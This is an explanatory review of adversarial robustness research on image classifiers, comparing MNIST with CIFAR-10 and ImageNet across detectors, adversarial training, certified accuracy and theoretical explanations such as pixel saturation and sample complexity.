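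A classifier should answer an ambiguous digit by reporting both possibilities in the right proportions. Suppose 60% of people see a 4 and 40% see a 9. A classifier that always picks one digit will agree with at most 60% of them. If it gives probability p to the 4 and 1 − p to the 9, its average loss over these people is

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p).

The average loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the classifier gives the 4 a probability of p = 0.6. At a probability of 0.99, the average loss rises to 1.85, even though the classifier picks the more popular digit. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains more generally that when several labels are plausible, none of them counts as wrong and a model needs to represent its uncertainty correctly.

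Specialists call this kind of doubt aleatoric uncertainty. It lies in the image, and more training data won't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of experience, as when a digit classifier sees a picture of a shirt. A common measure of a classifier's doubt, the entropy of its ten probabilities, mixes the two:

H = −(p₀ ln p₀ + p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₉ ln p₉).

An even split between two digits gives an entropy of H = 0.69, whether the image is a blend of a 4 and a 9 or a shirt that the network scores equally as a 3 and an 8. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) shows that the entropies of clothing images from Fashion-MNIST overlap heavily with those of ambiguous digits. It proposes also measuring how typical an image's internal features are of the training images. Atypical features indicate an unfamiliar image, while typical features with high entropy indicate an ambiguous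 one.

*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) follows the usual procedure, in which a network trains on MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST together, and Fashion-MNIST is used only in the test. Researchers then check whether the network's uncertainty scores separate the datasets. They report the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous digit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

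The separation score ignores which digits a network is uncertain between, so a network that split its probability between 1 and 8 on every blend of a 4 and a 9 could still get a perfect score. Machine-drawn digits may also look slightly different from scanned ones, and a network trained on both could learn to detect that difference instead of ambiguity. Comparing the network's probabilities with the proportions of people who see each digit would fix the first problem, but the stored labels of Ambiguous-MNIST come from a classifier rather than from people.

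Ambiguity also depends on what else the reader can see. Wagstaff shows a five-digit number whose last digit could pass for a 9, so a judge who sees only that digit has to guess. The full number also has a clear 9 in the middle, written by the same person, that looks different. This makes the last digit more likely to be something else, and its label is 5.

### Programs that search for failures

Software engineers test classifiers with programs that generate new inputs until the classifier gives an unexpected answer. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compares five of these programs, which work on different parts of the image-making process.

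DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly, DeepXplore by adding small patches or changing the brightness and DLFuzz by adding slight noise. Both also favour changes that activate more of the network's units, on the theory that a test should exercise as much of the network as possible.

Sinvad and Feature Perturbations both use a network that generates images of digits. Sinvad takes the list of numbers from which the network generates a digit, adds a random amount to one of them, and uses the classifier's output on the new image to steer the search towards images that it misclassifies. Feature Perturbations instead changes the output of the network's early layers. These layers control large-scale features of the image, so a small change there can reshape a stroke.

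DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector drawing whose curves are defined by a few control points, moves those points to change the strokes, and turns the drawing back into pixels. It searches for a varied set of digits close to where the classifier's answer changes.

Riccio and Tonella used each program to turn MNIST 5s into 100 images that a LeNet no longer labelled as 5. Two online assessors looked at each image and either named the digit or said there was none. The table's two columns of human judgements exclude images on which the assessors disagreed. The last two columns show the share of all 100 images that two automatic checkers, DAIV and SelfOracle, accepted as valid digits.

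| Program | People saw a digit | Of those, still a 5 | DAIV accepted | SelfOracle accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 35% | 35% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 37% | 85% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 97% | 100% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 90% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 97% | 100% |

Sinvad and Feature Perturbations produced convincing digits, but people no longer saw a 5 in 42% and 46% of the readable images, respectively. The LeNet no longer classified these images as 5s either, so it may well have been right about many of them. This differs from an invariance example, in which the digit changes but the classifier's output does not. A tester who counted every image as a failure would have attributed the generator's mistakes to the classifier.

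The drawing programs probably change so many labels because turning a 5 into another digit is an easy way to stop a classifier from outputting 5. DLFuzz is less able to do this because its noise barely alters the strokes. People saw the original digit in 93% of the readable MNIST images DeepJanus made, but in only 9% of the readable images when its method was applied to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

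These percentages come from one classifier and one starting digit. Two assessors are also too few to detect ambiguity reliably. If half of all people read an image as a 5 and half as a 6, two assessors will agree half the time, making the image look clear. Ten assessors would all agree on only one in 512 such images. Excluding images on which the assessors disagreed also removes some of the most ambiguous ones, though the assessors agreed about validity on at least 93% of the images from every program.

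Automatic checkers avoid the expense of asking people, but they measure how closely an image resembles their training data, not whether a person would see a digit in it. DAIV and SelfOracle each compress an image, reconstruct it and reject it if the result differs too much from the original. Both were trained on MNIST, so a grey background can be enough for rejection. Of the 75 DeepXplore images in which both assessors saw a digit, DAIV rejected 65 and SelfOracle 60. Both checkers accepted all 18 DeepXplore images that the assessors agreed contained no digit.

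## Which MNIST results failed to carry over to harder images?

Several defences that looked strong on MNIST did much worse on photographs, and a few stopped working. Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels, and some comes from ImageNet. Adversarial training helps on both, but it protects a smaller share of the images than on MNIST, and only against much smaller changes. The basic findings about attacks have carried over better than the defences have.

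### Detectors that worked only on digits

A detector flags images that someone may have tampered with, so that the system can reject them rather than try to classify them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers who knew that a detector was in place and attackers who didn't.

One of the ten detectors used kernel density estimation. It compares the activity in a network's last hidden layer with the activity that training images of the predicted class produce, and flags an image if the two are too different. This was the most effective detector on MNIST. Attackers who knew about it could still get past it, but they needed an average L2 change of 3.81, which people can begin to notice, compared with 2.05 for the unprotected network.

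On CIFAR-10, the same detector was "completely ineffective", even against attackers who didn't know about it. For 80% of the test photographs, the adversarial version matched the training images of its predicted class better than the original did. A detector that flags poor matches would therefore flag more clean photographs than adversarial ones.

The table shows how well five of the detectors performed against attackers who didn't know about them. A false alarm is a clean image that the detector flags.

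| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | Detected the attacks | Did not detect them |
| Principal components of the pixels | Detected the attacks | Found no difference |
| Network retrained with an extra class for adversarial images | 98.5% detected | 70% detected, 40% false alarms |
| Principal components of the hidden layers | 62% detected, 37% false alarms | 56% detected, 40% false alarms |
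| Dropout | 75% detected | 95% detected |

The second detector looks for variation in directions in which ordinary images hardly vary. On MNIST, these directions mostly involve border pixels, which are almost always 0 in real digits but which standard attacks turn faintly grey. The detector was therefore relying on how MNIST's creators framed the digits, and Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker could evade it by leaving the border unchanged.

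The third row is weaker evidence of failure than it appears, because that detector's designers never claimed it worked on CIFAR-10. The fourth detector had caught 80% of an older attack's adversarial images on ImageNet without false alarms, but it failed on both smaller datasets when Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. In that case, the MNIST results were no more misleading than the others.

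The dropout detector is the exception to the general pattern. It runs an image through the network many times, switching off random units each time, and flags the image if the answers vary. It caught a larger share of attacks on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, attackers who knew about the detector had to make changes about five times as large as they needed without it, compared with only 1.8 times as large on MNIST. But the larger changes were still invisible on CIFAR-10, while on MNIST they were close to being noticeable, so by visibility the detector did better on MNIST.

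Carlini and Wagner found that informed attackers could defeat all ten detectors they studied, including those that had done well on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, defences that had previously been tested only on MNIST typically made an accurate classifier impossible, missed even FGSM images, or were easier to defeat than the other defences. They concluded that testing on MNIST alone is not enough to establish security.

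### Redrawing photographs

ABS, the model by Schott and colleagues that classifies a digit by redrawing it, correctly classified 99.0% of clean MNIST images but only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs in a preliminary test. That was better than the 10% expected from guessing, but the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and Wagner used had an accuracy of 91.5%.

A classifier's robust accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy, so ABS's robust accuracy could have been at most 54%. The best adversarially trained networks now exceed that under attack. The test was only preliminary, so it is weak evidence of how well a redrawing classifier designed for photographs could do.

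Image generators have since helped on CIFAR-10 by supplying extra training images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists a 2023 network that kept 70.69% accuracy under attack after training with 50 million synthetic images. The images came from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. The classifier is an ordinary convolutional network that doesn't need the generator after training, so it avoids the main difficulty ABS faced, which was having to redraw every photograph it classified.

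The RobustBench leaderboard can't be used to determine how a classifier that redraws photographs would compare with these networks. It accepts only models that meet certain restrictions, so that its organisers can test every entry with the same standard attacks. A classifier as unusual as ABS may need its own attacks, which was already a difficulty on MNIST.

### Adversarial training on photographs

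Under the usual L-infinity budgets, an attacker can change each pixel by up to 76 of 256 brightness levels on MNIST (a budget of 0.3), 8 on CIFAR-10 (8/255) and 4 on ImageNet (4/255). Robust accuracies are lower on photographs even though the budgets are smaller, so the size of the budget can't explain the difference.

The RobustBench leaderboard tests its entries with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and also records a lower score if someone finds a stronger attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the leaderboard's results to compare 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary classifiers. The table combines figures from both with the MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues.

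| Network | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 98.8% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 (0.031) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, best in late 2020 | 8/255 (0.031) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, best in April 2026 | 8/255 (0.031) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, best in July 2026 | 4/255 (0.016) | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Mądry and colleagues' method achieved twice as high a robust accuracy on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, even though the perturbation budget on MNIST was almost ten times as large. The method still improved robustness on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network's robust accuracy is 0.0%.

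Later networks have narrowed the gap but not closed it. By late 2020, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 22 percentage points higher than that of the network of Mądry and colleagues, and by April 2026 it had risen by another 8. The leading CIFAR-10 network dates from 2024. On MNIST, the best certified networks have exceeded 94% accuracy under attack at 0.3.

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 required extra data. According to RobustBench, the leading network trained on 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10's own training set. The best entry that lists neither extra nor synthetic images has a robust accuracy of 58.09%. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues reached 88% using only the standard training digits.

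The results for photographs can also fall under a new attack. The second-placed CIFAR-10 network would rank first on its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but another attack reduced this to 73.10%. A lower-ranked network dropped from 71.28% to 64.20%. The ImageNet figure in the table is an AutoAttack result for a network built with the same technique as the second-placed CIFAR-10 network, so it may also be slightly too high.

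L2 comparisons that leave out the budgets can misleadingly suggest that robust classification is easier on photographs than on digits. Bunzel gives the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 87.28% at an L2 budget of 0.5. The L2-trained MNIST network of Tramèr and Boneh scored 71.8%, but at a budget of 2.

### The cost in clean accuracy

On MNIST, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by only 0.4 percentage points. The drop is larger on photographs. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found an average drop of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

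For many of the CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of exactly the same design and used a related network instead. This seems to have made little difference, since the average loss was 7.9 percentage points for the 41 models with exact matches. But the accuracies come from different papers and model collections, so differences in training may account for part of the loss.

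The contrast with MNIST is weaker if one compares proportional increases in error rate. On MNIST, adversarial training raised the error rate by a factor of about 1.5, from 0.8% to 1.2%. Bunzel's averages imply a similar factor on ImageNet, from roughly 18% to 27%, and a factor of about 2.5 on CIFAR-10, from roughly 5% to 12.5%. Classifiers make so few errors on MNIST to begin with that even a large proportional increase looks negligible.

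The best robust CIFAR-10 models now lose much less clean accuracy than the average. One RobustBench entry, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is slightly higher than the 94.78% of the leaderboard's ordinary network. But the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison scores 99.50%, so whether robustness still lowers clean accuracy depends on which ordinary classifier one would otherwise use.

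### Proofs on photographs

Certified accuracy fell even further. The training method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues reached 92.98% certified accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. For their CIFAR-10 network, RobustBench lists 32.24% certified accuracy at 8/255, and the network classifies only 44.73% of clean photographs correctly.

On photographs, the method failed to preserve the network's ability to classify unaltered images, but it still proved nearly all of the robustness the network had. AutoAttack left the CIFAR-10 network with 32.64% accuracy, only 0.4 percentage points above the certified figure. The best certified MNIST networks have a similarly small gap between proof and attack.

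By contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has no useful certificate but classifies 87.14% of clean photographs correctly and 44.04% under attack. A designer could have both a proof and high accuracy on MNIST, but choosing the network with the proof on CIFAR-10 meant losing 42 percentage points of clean accuracy and 11 of measured robust accuracy.

### Ordinary damage

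Adversarial training lowered average accuracy on MNIST-C, a set of digits altered by blur, noise and other corruptions, but Mu and Gilmer noted that it had raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted photographs. Testing only on digits would therefore have wrongly suggested that the method harms performance on them too.

The reversal may be partly due to the test sets containing different kinds of damage, but it still rules out a general claim that adversarial training makes classifiers worse at handling ordinary damage.

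### What did carry over

Adversarial examples exist on all of these datasets. An ordinary network on RobustBench classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but none when an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Carlini and Wagner made unprotected networks give a chosen wrong answer with an average L2 change of 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 change was about a twelfth as large, although a CIFAR-10 image contains nearly four times as many pixel values.

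Adversarial examples made for one model can also fool another on harder images. Szegedy and colleagues had found this transfer on MNIST, and the attacks between Inception networks described earlier show it on ImageNet. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST experiments, an average L2 change of 5.1, about 2.5 times the size needed against a known network, fooled a separately trained network 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, changes that transferred had to be about four times as large as those that didn't.

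Testing with weak attacks overstates robustness on both digits and photographs. The dropout detector caught 96% of MNIST images made with FGSM or the saliency map attack, but only 75% of those made with the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack. Another detector, designed for CIFAR-10, caught 99% of the images from the simpler attacks. Against Carlini-Wagner, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean photographs.

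Published defences have continued to fail in this way. Four entries at the bottom of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, from papers published in 2019 and 2020, have robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%, although each classifies at least 89% of clean photographs correctly. Even on harder images, a defence can still look robust if the researcher tests it with too weak an attack.

### The dispute over using MNIST

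Many specialists in attacks consider MNIST a poor dataset for testing defences. Carlini and colleagues advised researchers in their 2019 guidelines not to rely on it. Athalye and colleagues took a similar view in 2018. When a defence's designers claimed that it worked on both MNIST and a larger dataset, Athalye's team tested it on the larger one.

That choice makes sense for finding out whether a defence is useful beyond digits, but it leaves the claim about MNIST untested. A defence broken on CIFAR-10 might still work on digits, as kernel density estimation did to some extent. This matters little for security on photographs, but more for understanding why a method works on one kind of image and fails on another.

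Tramèr and Boneh defend MNIST on different grounds. Their networks remained vulnerable when attackers could choose between several norms, and they argue that failure on such a simple task is informative. If a method can't make a digit classifier robust, its designers need to solve that problem before they try photographs, which require far more computation. MNIST also requires little enough computation that researchers can train many networks or run many attacks on each one.

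The two positions are largely compatible, since a researcher can distrust successes on MNIST and still learn from failures. But failures don't always carry over either. Dropout detection looked less effective on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and adversarial training had opposite effects on damaged digits and damaged photographs. A failure on MNIST disproves the claim that a method works on every kind of image, but it is weaker evidence that the method will fail on photographs, especially if the failure comes from something peculiar to digits, such as their dark background.

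### How researchers use MNIST now

The main comparison of robust classifiers no longer includes MNIST. The four RobustBench tracks that Bunzel analysed cover CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. Studies comparing robust classifiers with people have also moved from digits to photographs. Golan and colleagues used digits in 2019, while *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines 21 robust ImageNet classifiers.

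MNIST is still common in research on certified accuracy (e.g. Kaulen et al., 2026) and software testing (e.g. Rahman and Eisty, 2025). Researchers also use it for general comparisons of network designs.

One such comparison shows how hard it is to compare digits and photographs on the same scale. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) fine-tuned three ImageNet-trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, then attacked each network with budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy under PGD across those budgets.

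| Network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.5% | 69.6–91.1% | 86.2% | 14.4–41.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.7% | 21.2–69.2% | 88.4% | 17.6–48.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 31.9–59.0% | 92.4% | 23.2–49.4% |

MobileNet-V2 appears to be by far the most robust of the three networks on MNIST but the least robust on CIFAR-10, which consists of photographs.

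The numbers are too doubtful to support that conclusion. Ordinary MNIST networks drop to about 0% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, so an undefended MobileNet-V2 could hardly keep 69.6% at budgets up to 0.5 if the attack were working properly. Random noise also reduced ResNet-50's MNIST accuracy to 7.31%, while PGD, which should be the stronger attack, left it at 31.9%.

The CIFAR-10 results are doubtful for a different reason. Under random noise, ResNet-50's highest accuracy at any setting was 51.15%, compared with 92.4% on clean photographs. If the smallest setting was 0.001, or about a quarter of one brightness level, noise at that setting should have had almost no effect. A mistake in preparing the images for the network could explain the drop. John and Behmanush also used the same range of budgets for every dataset, the largest of which was 16 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. To test whether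 MNIST rankings hold on photographs, a tester would need to check the attacks on each dataset and choose budgets at which people can still recognise the images.

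## Why is MNIST so different from photographs?

Researchers have proposed five reasons why classifiers are easier to defend on MNIST than on photographs: its pixels are nearly all black or white, robust training needs fewer examples of such images, its classes lie further apart, its images are smaller and less varied, and digits are easier to tell apart. The first reason has the strongest evidence. Changing only the pixel values of a dataset, while leaving its content recognisable, can change robust accuracy by tens of percentage points. The amount of training data also matters, but image size alone does not seem to.

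### Nearly black-and-white pixels

Thresholding undoes most small changes to an MNIST digit. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* calls this a peculiarity of MNIST and suggests it may explain why robustness to white-box attacks has been so hard to achieve on ImageNet. Photographs have many pixels of medium brightness, and an attacker can push any of these across a threshold.

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tested this idea by making MNIST more like photographs and CIFAR-10 more like MNIST. They smoothed the digits by averaging each pixel with its neighbours and keeping the average wherever it was brighter than the original. This surrounds each stroke with grey. For the photographs, they used a formula that pushes pixel values towards 0 and 1:

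x′ = ½ + ½·sign(2x − 1)·|2x − 1|^(2/p).

At level p = 2 the photograph stays the same. At level 4 a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.72, at level 16 it becomes 0.91, and at an infinite level the formula is equivalent to thresholding. Levels below 2 make the photograph greyer.

Ding and colleagues trained new networks on each version and attacked them on that same version, so no network was tested on an unfamiliar kind of image. The table shows accuracies in per cent. The attack budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

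| Images | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, thresholded | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 pixels | 99.0 | 98.7 | 89.6 |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 pixels | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 (greyer) | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
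| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-10, thresholded | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 |

Smoothing hardly affected ordinary networks but lowered the adversarially trained networks' accuracy under attack by 12 percentage points. Saturating the photographs to level 16 lowered ordinary networks' accuracy by 2 points and raised robust accuracy by 36. At that level, attacks lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only half a point, so nearly all its errors were on photographs it misclassified even without an attack.

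These results don't offer a way to defend photographs. In the experiment, the attacker changes an image after saturation has pushed its pixel values toward 0 or 1. If a classifier saturated ordinary photographs, the attacker would change them first, and saturation would magnify the changes. At level 4, pixel values of 0.48 and 0.52 become 0.4 and 0.6, so a difference of 0.04, which an attacker could produce within the budget, grows to 0.2.

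The accuracies under attack are probably somewhat too high, because Ding and colleagues used 40 PGD steps on MNIST and only 10 on CIFAR-10. Their certified results don't depend on the strength of an attack. With a training method by Wong and Kolter, they certified 97.00% of thresholded test digits at a budget of 0.3, but only 62.30% of the original digits. Even the heavily tuned networks of Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reached only 94.00% on the original digits, so rounding the grey edges of the strokes to black or white raised certified accuracy more than eight years of better training methods did.

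### Why the same task can become harder to defend

A reversible change to every image can't lower the best possible clean accuracy, because a classifier could reverse it before answering. The change can lower the best possible robust accuracy, though, because the attacker's budget applies to the changed image.

Ding and colleagues illustrate this with images whose pixels are all random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the label depends on whether the first pixel is above 0.5. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can change the answer only if that pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, which is true of 20% of images. Now rearrange the images reversibly so that the label depends on whether the average of all the pixels is above 0.5. With 784 pixels, the average of a random image is typically within about 0.01 of 0.5, and an attacker who changes every pixel by 0.1 can move it much further than that. By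 their formula, the attacker succeeds on at least

1 − 1/(4 × 784 × 0.1²) = 96.8%

of images. A perfect classifier exists in both cases, but in the second it is almost defenceless.

They also tested two simple explanations for why black-and-white pixels help. One is that a pixel at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which leaves the attacker less room. If this were the reason, letting the attacker push pixels below 0 and above 1 should cause many more errors. When they allowed this, accuracy stayed at 95.1% on the original digits and fell only from 79.7% to 79.4% on thresholded photographs. The largest drop was on thresholded digits, from 98.1% to 96.1%.

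The other possible explanation is that pushing pixel values apart also increases the distance between classes. To test this, the contrast of original and thresholded digits was reduced until the average L2 distance between digits of different classes matched that of digits smoothed over 5 pixels. With the distances matched, robust accuracy was 89.6% on the smoothed digits, 94.9% on the original digits and 98.5% on the thresholded digits, so average distance can't be the whole explanation.

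The thresholded digits kept their advantage because reducing the contrast left a wide gap between the two pixel values. Their background pixels rose to about 0.1 and their ink pixels fell to about 0.9. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can raise the background only to 0.4 and lower the ink only to 0.6, so a cut-off at 0.5 still separates them. Smoothing fills this gap with grey pixels that the attacker can push to either side of the cut-off.

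This effect isn't limited to digits. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images the same size as MNIST's, Ding and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 81.2% accuracy on clean images and 65.3% under attack. When they replaced each picture with a black-and-white drawing of its edges, the clean accuracy of ordinary networks fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack rose to 86.6%.

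However, pixel values don't explain the whole difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 83.1% even on the smoothest digits, nearly twice the 43.2% on ordinary photographs, although the attacker's budget was almost ten times as large on the digits.

### How many examples does robustness need?

An adversarially trained network may also fail on new images because it was trained on too few. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that a CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks on almost all its training photographs but on only 47% of test photographs. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was around 90% on the test digits and not much higher on the training digits.

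They studied two artificial datasets, simple enough for proofs, to find out whether this reflects a poor training method or a real shortage of examples. In the first, the average image is θ for class + and −θ for class −, where θ has d pixels whose values have a typical size of 1. Each example is its class's average plus independent Gaussian noise in every pixel, with a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4). Any single pixel is too noisy to reveal the class, but weak evidence from hundreds of pixels adds up, so one training example is enough to classify 99% of new ones correctly.

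Robust classification needs more. For an L-infinity budget ε, Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number of training examples n must satisfy

n ≥ c·ε²√d / log d,

where c is a constant, and that a number proportional to ε²√d is enough. The lower limit holds for every possible training method, so a cleverer algorithm can't avoid it.

A rough calculation shows where √d comes from. Suppose a linear classifier uses the average of its n training examples, with signs reversed for the class −, as its weights. Each weight is then off by about σ/√n. On a typical new example, the true pattern adds about d to the score. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε can exploit all the errors in the weights at once and remove about

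ε × d × σ/√n.

This is smaller than d only if n is greater than ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d. Quadrupling the number of pixels in this dataset therefore doubles the number of examples needed. The proof of the lower limit uses one fixed change for each class, which works against every classifier trained on the same examples. Attacks therefore transfer between models in the artificial data too.

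The second dataset imitates MNIST. Every pixel is −1 or +1, and each class has a fixed pattern of these values. A pixel matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ, where τ is small, so a single pixel is again weak evidence of the class. One example is enough for 99% clean accuracy if τ is at least proportional to d^(−1/4), but linear classifiers still need many more to be robust.

A threshold removes the need for extra training examples. As long as the attacker changes each pixel by less than 1, a threshold at 0 restores the original image exactly. The classifier then only has to be accurate on clean images, and one training example is enough for that. No threshold can do this for Gaussian data, because there is no gap between the pixel values.

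Schmidt and colleagues then trained networks on subsets of three real datasets. On all three, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more training images than reaching it on clean images. The difference was clearest on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with more than 600,000 training images, where clean accuracy stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did.

On MNIST, researchers replaced the network's first layer with two fixed filters, max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)). At ε = 0.3, these have the same cut-offs that the MNIST challenge network had learned by itself. Networks with the filters needed far fewer training digits to become robust. Even without adversarial training, a network with them nearly matched the best results of the time at ε = 0.1. The filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, which consists of photographs rather than nearly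 black-and-white images, and this closely matches the theory.

Other experiments suggest that a lack of training data limits robustness more on photographs than on digits. Ding and colleagues found that robust accuracy on their MNIST variants stopped rising after about 27,000 training images, but on CIFAR-10 it was still rising when they used all 50,000. Their large CIFAR-10 network had 90.3% robust accuracy on training photographs and 43.2% on test photographs. A network a quarter as wide did slightly better on the test photographs, at 45.5%, so using a larger network did not make up for having too few images.

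Training on more images has since helped on CIFAR-10, but the leading RobustBench network, trained with 300 million synthetic images, still falls short of the results on MNIST. Synthetic images may be less useful for training than the same number of new photographs, so this doesn't show how much real data could achieve.

A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the drop on smoothed digits either. Those sets contain as many images as MNIST, and adding more stopped helping. However, Ding and colleagues only had enough digits to go from 27,000 to 60,000 images, and a much larger set might have shown a slow improvement.

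### Are the classes further apart?

If two images with different labels were nearly identical, no classifier could be robust on both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked for this in real datasets by searching for the smallest L-infinity distance between any two images of different classes. The table's last column divides the distance between training images by the perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 for MNIST, and the second row adds the more common 0.3. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad classes.

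| Dataset | Budget | Closest training images | Closest test and training images | Distance ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. MNIST's classes are more than three times as far apart as CIFAR-10's, but the usual budget on MNIST is almost ten times as large, so the photographs' classes are farther apart relative to the budget. If this relative distance determined how hard a dataset is to defend, CIFAR-10 would be easier to defend than MNIST with a budget of 0.3.

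If the classes are more than twice the budget apart, a robust classifier is guaranteed to exist. Yang and colleagues prove this with a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart. After a change smaller than r, a clean image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

This classifier requires every image that belongs to each class, which no training set provides. A practical version compares a new image with the training images only, and it works badly. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) reports an accuracy of 21.08% for a nearest-neighbour classifier on clean MNIST digits. That classifier presumably uses L-infinity distance, since nearest neighbour with L2 distance scores about 97%. Two images of the same digit can have an L-infinity distance of 1, the largest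 possible, because a single pixel that is black in one and white in the other is enough. A new 3 can therefore be closer to some 8 in the training set than to any of the 3s, even though no 8 is very close.

The distances in the table also leave out images that people can recognise but that aren't in MNIST. At 0.3, MNIST's classes are far enough apart for the guarantee, yet judges gave 26% of a sample of digits a new label after hand edits within that budget. A classifier that satisfied the guarantee would get the relabelled digits wrong.

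The theorem doesn't establish whether an ordinary network could represent such a classifier. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained networks on the test images as well. Under attack, these networks kept 99.98% accuracy on MNIST at 0.1, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. The scores don't measure performance on new images, but they show that the networks were flexible enough to fit robust answers for nearly every photograph in the test sets. When trained normally, on the training images alone, a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy was 50 percentage points lower on test photographs than on training photographs. On MNIST the difference was at most 3 points.

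This supports Schmidt and colleagues' view that robustness on photographs fails mainly on images outside the training set. Dropout, a standard remedy for such failures, raised Yang and colleagues' best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 48.58% to 52.32%.

### Image size and variety

A full-size ImageNet photograph has far more pixels than an MNIST digit, and small changes to many pixels can add up, so some researchers suspected that large images are inherently harder to defend. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues examined this idea in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) using isoperimetric inequalities, theorems that limit how small the boundary of a region with a given volume can be.

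In a space with many dimensions, a region that fills half the space has a boundary close to almost every point. If a classifier gives a label to at most half of all possible images, most images with that label must therefore be close to images with another one. For changes of L2 size ε, Shafahi and colleagues proved that the share of a class's images that the classifier either misreads or could be made to misread is at least

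1 − U·exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U measures how concentrated the class is. It equals 1 if the images are spread evenly over all possible pixel values, and it grows as they are concentrated in a smaller part of that space.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 99.97%. Real digits are far more concentrated. If the same 100 border pixels are below 0.1 in every image of some digit, those images fill at most a fraction 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the space, so U is at least 10¹⁰⁰. The formula then doesn't guarantee any adversarial examples until ε reaches about 6, well above the usual L2 budgets on MNIST of 1.5 or 2. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out robust digit classifiers, but it doesn't show that they exist either. It is even weaker for L-infinity attacks, where it usually guarantees nothing at budgets below 1.

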